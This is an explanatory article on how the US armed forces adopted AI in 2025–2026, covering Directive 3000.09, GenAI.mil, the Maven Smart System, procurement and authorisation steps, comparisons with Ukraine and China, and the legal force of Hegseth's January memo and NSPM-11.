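# Military adoption of AI and the effect of wartime mobilisation on restraint in AI development

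## What military AI, mobilisation and restraint mean

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies for any purpose, from paperwork to weapons. Armed forces have used narrow forms of it for decades, usually software that a contractor wrote for a single job. In the 2020s they also began to buy general-purpose models from private companies, and several governments now describe military adoption of AI as a matter of wartime urgency. People who debate whether this urgency makes states less willing to restrain AI tend to misunderstand one another, partly because "military AI", "mobilisation" and "restraint" each cover several things.

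### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI is used for office work. GenAI.mil, a platform run by the Pentagon (the US defence department), gives service members access to commercial models of the kind that civilians use to draft and summarise text. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* lists both GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System, which handles intelligence and targeting, as products of the same office. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information and proposes targets or actions for people to decide on. Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Delta now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through a chatbot.

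Autonomy in weapons is a separate matter, and older than most of today's AI. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy a radar transmitter on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses it alongside the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that stays in the air until it finds something to strike). Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no link to an operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so it calls for some caution. The CSIS paper is also inconsistent, because it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone.

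The fourth use is cyber operations. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to make the cyber defence of those systems a priority (Federal Register, 2026). This measure is defensive, but a model that finds a flaw in a program can help an intruder exploit it as well as help the owner repair it. This is presumably why the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack.

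One commercial product can serve several of these purposes. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, learns many skills at once from a very broad body of text and code. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a single model can now hold a conversation, write software, translate and reason about strategy. An office clerk, an intelligence analyst and a cyber specialist can therefore use the same model, each with different data, tools and instructions.

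This point generally does not apply to the software that steers a cheap drone in its last seconds of flight, which is typically small and specialised. Pruet and colleagues leave such systems out of their analysis, though they think the boundary between them and general models is blurring. (OpenAI sells general models, so it has some interest in that view.) Where the point does hold, nothing in the model itself separates paperwork from targeting, so someone has to draw that line by contract, technical controls or law. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic, over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, was partly about who draws it.

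### Mobilisation, declared and actual

Mobilisation ordinarily means organising a state for war. The state calls up reservists, converts factories to make munitions, raises money and takes legal powers that it does not hold in peacetime. In AI mobilisation, a government redirects people, money, industry or law towards military AI and declares this a matter of wartime urgency.

The redirection can come long after the declaration. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Two months later the project's leaders circulated a one-page memo of deadlines, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command then had an approved mission but no permanent commander. The leaders were to confer with Congress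 about its powers by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have a first working version by 1 October 2027.

The command's legal basis was also unsettled. Vincent writes that a new command of this type must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command under existing law, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days, and that only the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the provision and a precedent (Space Command in 2019). It also reports that a small Pentagon office had already gained the power to coordinate spending on autonomy and to recommend where money should move, while most of the money stayed with the army, navy and air force.

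Budgets show the same gap. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that dates from late 2025, started with $225 million. CSIS puts the fiscal year 2027 request for it at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. A request that large is strong evidence of intentions, but it remains a declaration until Congress appropriates the money. The useful test of any claimed mobilisation is whether people, funds, production or legal powers have actually moved.

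### Two kinds of restraint

Limits on use govern which decisions AI may make in war or intelligence, against which targets and under whose supervision. One example is a rule that an officer must approve each strike. Limits on development govern how fast, how far or under what conditions anyone may build more capable AI, such as a ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train a model.

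The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before "formal development" begins. Despite the word "development", this counts as a limit on the use of AI, because the approval covers a particular weapon and does not slow the training of the next frontier model.

A state can accept limits on how its armed forces use AI while refusing limits on AI development, and the United States comes close to doing so. In November 2023 the State Department issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But US policy resists limits on development. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in the White House's *Promoting Advanced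 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) the president attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The example is slightly imperfect. The Biden administration issued the declaration and the Trump administration issued the two orders, so no one chose the combination as a package. The refusal also applies only to binding rules. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and outside audits for frontier models. Still, the two positions are compatible, because a government that promises to supervise its weapons carefully gives up nothing in the race to train better models. The opposite combination is also possible, since a state could agree to a limit on training while accepting no restrictions on the weapons it already has.

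### Directive 3000.09

The best-known limit on military use of AI is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December.

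The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". This definition depends on the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. It covers weapons that a person watches and can stop, often called "human on the loop", and those that run with nobody watching ("out of the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon ("in the loop") may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is the standard example.

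A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not tanks as a class. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Classification can also depend on how the same hardware is used. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

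The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not fix a level, and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service stresses that judgment is broader than manual control and concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, a commander who understands how a weapon behaves and decides to release it over a given area for a given hour could meet the standard, even if nobody approves each strike.

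Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend, that realistic tests support it, and that lawyers have examined it.

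The exemptions from review are fairly wide. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vessels or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review altogether in cases of "urgent military need". The policy allowed such waivers well before anyone spoke of AI mobilisation, though Congress now requires notice of them.

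The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or generally require a human in the loop. Press reports often get this wrong, and official statements can add to the confusion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If accurate, that describes current practice, which the department could change without breaching the directive. The same report quotes targeting doctrine from April 2026 on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

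Critics object to both what the revised directive permits and what it leaves out. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, and not radically different from the 2012 version. The directive still excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which CSIS considers a larger gap. When targeting software chooses what to strike and directs a drone to it, the software makes the selection, but people applying the directive still tend to focus on the drone. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets. Just Security thinks clarifying the existing categories would be enough. The disagreement matters for Maven and its successors because a decision-support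 system is close to autonomous in practice if its users approve whatever it proposes.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Recent American documents may also use "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". His stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human beings across the board. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order's term for now carries the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it would include a simple program that forecasts demand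 for spare parts.

The order does not change statutes, contracts or earlier presidential actions, so Directive 3000.09 and Executive Order 14409 still use the term "AI". It also called for a draft of a new legal definition by late November 2026, but only Congress can enact one. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office but kept the same mission. Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) dates the change to 13 November. The Pentagon has used a second name, the Department of War, since September 2025.

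### A short chronology

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. That year a team in Toronto showed that deep neural networks could recognise images much better than earlier methods, so the policy is about as old as the technique behind most current military AI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use such software to pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and became a programme of record in March 2026, which means it is now an established acquisition programme rather than an experiment.

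Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. NSPM-11 followed on 5 June, with an instruction to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains".

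## How AI reaches the armed forces

In the United States, getting an AI model to soldiers takes several steps, even after an order to accelerate. Someone first has to state a need, sign a contract, get permission to run the software on a military network and test it. Installation on classified networks, training and updates follow. The steps overlap, and some are minimal for office software, but different people control each one, and a delay in any of them can delay the rest.

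### From a need to a contract

A unit, one of the services or the Pentagon's leadership may identify a need for an AI tool. The Army organises its purchasing around vehicles, aircraft and soldiers' equipment, so its AI needs are usually tied to one of these. A targeting aid for a vehicle, for example, becomes part of that vehicle's programme. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, warns in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that offices working this way can build incompatible versions of the same tool. The Air Force wrote a guidebook with MIT that advises buyers to identify the cause of a problem before looking for software to fix it, but the advice is not binding and programme offices follow it unevenly.

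Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sets research priorities for the whole department, but each service spends its own research money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that Michael has little guarantee that the services' projects match his priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

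A contracting officer then signs the contract. For new technology this is often an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that his office had cut the time for awarding these agreements from years to as little as 45 days. That is presumably the best case, and it covers only the award, not the other steps required before anyone can use the product.

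Buyers can also find it hard to judge what a company is offering. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate proposals and found AI costs hard to understand. The agencies did not regularly collect lessons from one purchase to apply to the next. After a purchase, a commercial licence may cover only one programme, one group of users or one setting, so a second service that wants the same model may need a lawyer to read the contract first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into future contracts. These terms would remove many such restrictions, and some developers have resisted them.

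### Permission to run on a network

Before AI software can run on a military network, a senior official has to sign an authority to operate, which formally accepts the security risk of running that system in a particular setting. The office that owns the system first works out how much harm a breach would do and chooses security controls to match, such as encryption, activity logs and limits on who may log in. Assessors check the controls and list the weaknesses that remain. The official then accepts the remaining risk, attaches conditions or refuses. The decision is about security, not accuracy, so a chatbot that invents regulations could still be approved.

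Courtney reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. Hegseth's January memo sets a target of 30 days from a model's public release to its deployment. The Army also needs a separate assessment for each setting, because permission to run a model on its office network does not extend to disconnected devices in the field.

The memo also set up a monthly board that can waive rules not fixed by statute. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would prefer a permanent system with three tiers. Chatbots and summarising tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence and logistics aids already certified by one service would get a 15-day review in another service, and weapons and targeting software would go through full testing. This seems sensible for office work, but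 the middle tier is more doubtful because what an intelligence aid picks out may be on a target list the same day.

ChatGPT's rollout gives a rough idea of how quickly the US military adopts AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join the GenAI.mil platform (Breaking Defense, *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, 2026). Staff could use it from 31 August, more than six months later. Contract terms or engineering may have caused much of that delay, so it does not show exactly how long authorisation took. Still, ChatGPT took this long even though it was one of the best-known AI products in the world, had the defense secretary's backing and was only for unclassified work.

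### Testing

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems sets out three stages. Testers examine the model alone, then the model inside the larger system, and finally the whole system as its users operate it. They must use government data that the contractor did not train on, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen. The programme then assembles an "assurance case", a structured argument from test evidence that the system is trustworthy enough to field in a stated range of conditions. Testing has no standard duration, and a weapon needs far more of it than a tool for summarising memos.

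The services do not have to accept one another's test results. Courtney imagines that the Air Force has certified an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and that the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start from scratch and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney accepts that some retesting would be reasonable, since ships' turbines differ from aircraft engines, but objects that each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to produce a department-wide framework for assessing models by June 2027.

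The more urgent gap, in his view, is that the manual does not require testers to attack a model deliberately. A recognition model could therefore pass its tests in fog and poor light but still fail when an enemy paints a pattern on a vehicle to confuse the model. Congress has separately ordered security rules for AI.

### Classified networks, training and updates

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by "impact level". Level 5 includes sensitive unclassified material, and level 6 covers information up to secret. Recent announcements mention a level 7, apparently for more highly classified networks. GenAI.mil's tools began at level 5. According to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, the Pentagon announced versions for levels 6 and 7 in May 2026. The news digest AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) names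 eight companies with agreements to supply these networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

After making an agreement of this kind, a company still has to get its model working on classified networks. These have no ordinary connection to the internet, so the company cannot simply serve the model from its own data centres. It has to install the model in approved data centres, and people with security clearances have to bring in each new version.

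Training has lagged far behind access. By May 2026, Stanley testified, GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people to use it, or about one user in 40. AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command, told its personnel that they can take courses online and that the site displays reminders to double-check its output. This may be enough for drafting letters but probably not for military decisions. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need rigorous testing and training to learn when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate.

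An updated AI system can do worse on tasks that the old version handled well, so quick updates conflict with careful testing. Accuracy can also drift without an update, as conditions in the field diverge from those in the training data. Programme managers are supposed to watch for this, but Courtney points out that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered concentrate on new capabilities. A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026 goes somewhat further. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test code, have a person approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and monitor AI tools in operation.

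### Maven, from pilot to standard tool

Project Maven's image-recognition software was meant to meet a narrow need. In 2017, intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. According to Stanley, the recognition models worked but did not help much at first, because the analysts were still copying findings into PowerPoint and moving between eight disconnected screens. The project then placed engineers with military units to study their work and built the software around it.

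The result was the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, maps and targeting in one interface. Google worked on the original project but left after staff protests in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor for the later system. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By May 2026 the system had over 50,000 users, from deployed operators to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Stanley also reported a fourfold rise in users, which he linked to the war with Iran.

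Maven went through the usual steps out of order. Thousands of people were using it well before March 2026, when the Pentagon ordered that it become a programme of record. The order came almost nine years after the project began, and in May Stanley said the change was still under way. The new status may slow Maven down, since Stanley thinks traditional programmes of record are built for scale, not speed.

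Maven is also an unusual case, because it had senior support from the start, its own engineers and a problem that happened to suit image recognition. In 2022 GAO counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon, most of them still in research. Only 23 of the Army's roughly 232 projects and about 39 of the Navy's 215 had reached procurement, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022).

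### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil took a much shorter path, mainly because it brought existing products to unclassified office work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Starshield AI. Any service member or civilian employee with a Pentagon access card can use GenAI.mil on the department's unclassified network. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as intended uses of ChatGPT Mil, and adds market research and supply chains for Grok.

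The usage figures are large but hard to interpret. The Pentagon claimed 1.1 million unique users in February, two months after the launch. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the total had reached almost 1.7 million by the start of July. It was still about 1.7 million at the end of August. These figures appear to count everyone who had ever logged in. The share of staff is also uncertain, because 1.7 million is rather more than half of the 3 million workforce given by Fortune (2026) but slightly less than half of the 3.5 million figure Michael has used.

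DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June Michael said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the number of daily users as 1.5 million. This is hard to believe, because fewer than 1.7 million people had ever logged in by July, and nearly all of them would have had to use the site daily. Michael was more likely quoting the total number of people who had ever logged in.

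A later figure is better evidence of current use because it covers a fixed period. In September a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is well above the total for the first nine months. Either ChatGPT's arrival attracted at least 300,000 new people within about three weeks, which is possible, or the Pentagon had changed how it counts users.

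Hegseth had also told the whole workforce to log in immediately and use AI "every single day", according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* by Lopez, a Pentagon writer. People tend to follow such an order, so their logging in does not necessarily mean that they find the tool useful. SOAA reports that some users thought the AI tools they had before GenAI.mil were more advanced.

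### What the figures measure

Spending figures mostly show what the Pentagon may buy. The value of Palantir's contract is a ceiling, as are the values of the $200 million contracts that the Pentagon gave to each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. Budget lines also make it difficult to tell how much money goes to AI. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of this was for aircraft, boats and vehicles, with a much smaller part for software. The far larger 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has the same problem, since it includes the full cost of each drone, however simple its AI is. Private investment, which reflects what investors expect armies to buy, has grown too. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7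 billion from venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, over twice the total for 2024.

GAO looked more closely at ten projects in a report of 14 October 2026. The Russian state outlet Vesti described seven of them on 26 November, apparently from the same report:

- sensors on the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle that find and track enemy drones
- target recognition for the Navy's uncrewed vessels
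- a special operations system, CHAOS, that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together
- AI agents for cyber operations, which Cyber Command is building with Johns Hopkins University
- AI agents that advise Marine battalions and smaller units when they lose contact with headquarters
- software that searches satellite images and video for military objects
- a Space Force tool for telling disguised weapons from ordinary debris

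These ten projects are much closer to combat than GenAI.mil, but several are still in development. GAO surveyed one official from each project, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021 and are non-binding guidance. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This may be a good sign, because a careful team would look for risks and find some, and the other four projects are arguably more worrying.

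Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot tell us how the rest are doing. The survey also asked how officials manage their projects, so it cannot show whether the systems work. (The 300 should not be set against the 685 of 2022 as if projects had disappeared, because the two counts may well include different things.)

Evidence of military benefit is the weakest of all. Michael says that GenAI.mil can draft a report to Congress in five hours, when it would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* repeats the claim, with no sign that anyone measured the quality of the report or the time people spent correcting it. Stanley claims far more for Maven, but his figures do not agree. In one passage he says that targeting timelines in the Iran war fell from days to seconds, and in another that the time to synchronise targeting fell from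 weeks to hours. He may have meant different parts of the process. Speed is a benefit only if the decisions are at least as good as before, and his testimony does not compare accuracy or results with and without the system.

### Why adoption stalls

Data is the oldest obstacle. A model the Navy trained on sonar recordings is useless to the Army until somebody retrains it on Army data, which the Army may label and store differently. Secrecy makes this worse. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* identified over-restrictive classification as a significant hindrance to sharing command data, and the officials its auditors interviewed knew of no organisation working on a solution. Hegseth's January memo orders every part of the department to list its data in catalogues. Courtney thinks this will help people find data but will not make it compatible.

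Secure computing is also scarce. Large models need many specialised chips, and for classified work those chips must be in approved buildings. Stanley described a plan for national data centres of 100 megawatts or more, regional centres of at least 10, and movable units of up to one megawatt for troops in the field. New facilities normally take three to five years, so the Pentagon intends to use companies' existing capacity in the meantime. Relying on commercial sites may leave it exposed to attack. Stanley also testified that Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

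People who can test and oversee AI are perhaps the scarcest resource. In 2021 Congress's advisers on AI named the Pentagon's shortage of talent as one of the greatest obstacles to its readiness, according to a GAO review of the AI workforce. The division that helps the rest of the department apply its responsible-AI principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, Military Times reports, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council meant to share experience between offices did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. It accepted GAO's recommendations on the staff and the council, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

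Not every project has to go through these people, so a shortage of them will not always slow things down. A project can instead go ahead with less advice and checking, which may be a bigger problem than delay. Hegseth has openly accepted some of this risk, arguing in a January speech that moving too slowly is more dangerous to national security than "imperfect alignment".

Dependence on a single supplier is the last of the recurring obstacles. The Pentagon presented adding Grok to GenAI.mil partly as a way to avoid it. With three models on one site, staff can switch if one gets worse or its maker withdraws. Replacing Maven would be much harder, because tens of thousands of people work in Palantir's interface, and their data and habits are tied to it. Hegseth's memo requires modular designs that other companies can connect to without the original contractor's help. This would help with new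 systems if programme managers enforce it, but older contracts would keep their terms.

### Ukraine's short loop

In Ukraine, changes to drones often begin with a unit at the front. If Russian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, for example, the unit tells the maker, sometimes directly. The maker then changes the radio or adds software that keeps the drone on its target for the last stretch of flight, and the new version may reach the front within weeks. Stanley wants the Pentagon to copy this process, and stresses that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each.

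The Ukrainian government has built some feedback from combat units into its purchasing. Brave1, a state body set up in 2023, funds defence start-ups and runs an online market where units order equipment. Units upload video of their strikes and, once officials have checked it, receive points to spend on more drones. Makers can therefore see what units want, and the state accumulates combat footage that can help developers train recognition software. Units also record what they see and do in Delta, a shared battlefield system that began as a volunteers' map.

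The feedback loop is short partly because soldiers test the software by using it in combat, so a bad update may lose a few cheap drones or get people killed. Units will also tend to favour whatever earns points and shows up on video, which leaves less reward for work like repairing equipment or deceiving the enemy. Testing in combat suits small, specialised software on cheap hardware, where failures show quickly. A general model that summarises intelligence could be wrong for months before anyone noticed. An army at peace would lack the daily combat that supplies the data, so the Pentagon could adopt Ukraine's purchasing rules and still not match its speed.

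### China's civilian suppliers

The Chinese state has tried for years to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, under a policy it calls military-civil fusion. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from public procurement notices. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. They found that most suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not the old state-owned arms makers.

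A larger 2025 study from the same university, by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, covered more than 2,800 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were still the leading winners, but many younger firms and civilian universities also won contracts. The two results are compatible, because many small companies can win one or two contracts each while a few state groups win repeatedly. Together, they make it hard to describe China's system as either a closed state industry or an open market.

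Procurement notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most important ones, and a winning bid does not show that a unit ever used the product. China has no equivalent of the GAO report, so claims that it is adopting military AI faster than the United States usually depend on purchases and stated plans.

The breadth of China's suppliers may matter more than any single contract. Bego divides the AI race into three races, to build the most capable models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. She expects China and some smaller countries to be better placed in the last two. If she is right, an army that can draw on hundreds of ordinary companies could do well without the best model, at least in the many military jobs that don't require it.

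## What a declaration of AI mobilisation changes

"AI mobilisation" has no meaning in US law. Statutes give the government special powers in a declared war or a national emergency, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 and President Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June rely on neither. Both are ordinary orders to officials. The effect of such an order depends on the instrument it uses, and wartime language adds nothing to its legal force. Six instruments recur, and most documents combine several.

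| Instrument | Legal force | US example | Can outsiders check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation | None by itself | The aim of an "AI-first" force | Hardly, because nothing would count as failure |
| Deadline | Binds officials, usually with no penalty for missing it | The 11 dated tasks in NSPM-11 | Only where the product is public |
| Waiver of internal rules | Full force over the Pentagon's own rules, none over statutes | The January memo's waiver board | Only if the Pentagon discloses the waivers |
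| Procurement exception | As much as the underlying statute allows | "Other transaction" agreements | Partly, since a contract award does not show that the product works |
| Budget | A request has none, an appropriation is law | The $54 billion request for autonomous warfare | Yes, apart from classified spending |
| New organisation | Varies: the secretary can create an office, but a combatant command needs the president or Congress | The Autonomous Warfare Command | Yes, through its commander, staff and money |

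An order from the defence secretary binds everyone below him, but its effect depends largely on whether anyone follows up. The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles of 2021 also came in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review of ten AI projects, described that memo to KJZZ as a signal of what the department wanted. Hegseth backed his own memo with named leaders and monthly reports, while the principles had only an understaffed office behind them. His memo is therefore much more likely to change what people do, even though the two have much the same legal form.

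### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The memo's stated aim is to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back". The phrase is an exhortation, because it sets no standard that a unit could fail to meet. Seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks as they would in a war. The wartime language therefore reflected a view about competition with rivals, chiefly China, rather than any fighting under way.

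The more concrete part is a list of seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader:

- Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with AI and against it
- Agent Network, for AI agents that help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes
- Ender's Foundry, for AI-driven simulation
- Open Arsenal, for turning technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new capabilities in hours instead of years
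- Project Grant, for making deterrence more responsive (the published description is vague)
- GenAI.mil
- Enterprise Agents, for AI agents in office work

Hegseth wanted first demonstrations by July 2026. Of the seven projects, GenAI.mil is the easiest to follow from outside, but it had opened a month before the memo, so the declaration contributed at most to its growth. Agent Network also shows some movement. In June the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, and its AI chief described them to reporters as a network of agents, according to NDTV. This is weaker evidence than a unit using the tools. The other five projects are harder to judge, since demonstrations can take place in private and project leaders report progress to their superiors, not to the public.

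The memo's strongest provision is probably the waiver. The monthly board can waive most of the Pentagon's own rules on network security, testing and contracting. It cannot waive the laws that require competition for most contracts, the law that requires major weapons to pass independent operational tests before full production, or the law of armed conflict.

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American limit on military use of AI, is also an internal rule, so in principle the secretary can let others waive it. The directive itself allows only the deputy secretary to waive it, so the board would presumably need that official's agreement. Still, the limit depends on the department's willingness to keep it, and outsiders would learn of a waiver only through Congress or a leak.

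A later memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, shows in more detail what faster procedure involves. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the memo's terms. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless something material has changed. Lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of getting the information they need. Approvers must issue interim permission where tests point to a low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. If an office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's staff.

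An official can ordinarily stop a project by doing nothing, but under this memo inaction becomes a problem for the official. Commanders must also count delay as a risk, as well as the weapon's own risks. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems, so it is a fairly clear example of speeding up approval without loosening limits on use. However, the ten-day legal review could become less thorough if the lawyers have too many systems to examine.

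### NSPM-11 and its eleven deadlines

NSPM-11 covers more of the government than Hegseth's memo because Trump addressed it to the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments as well as the Pentagon. It gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it, and its programmes depend on funding from Congress. The White House published it as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which groups its policy under four "pillars".

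Adoption means finding missions where AI would help, removing "unnecessary barriers" and giving staff the most advanced models without delay. Under adaptation, agencies start from commercial or open-source AI and customise it, or build their own, where security or the mission rules out an ordinary product. Assurance requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with testing to match, and includes terms that stop suppliers from switching off or altering a system. The fourth pillar, accountability, forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI.

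Under the assurance pillar, controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that chose its own targets could meet this standard if someone was able to watch it and intervene. The memorandum criticises rival states for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but its four pillars do not require a person to approve an attack.

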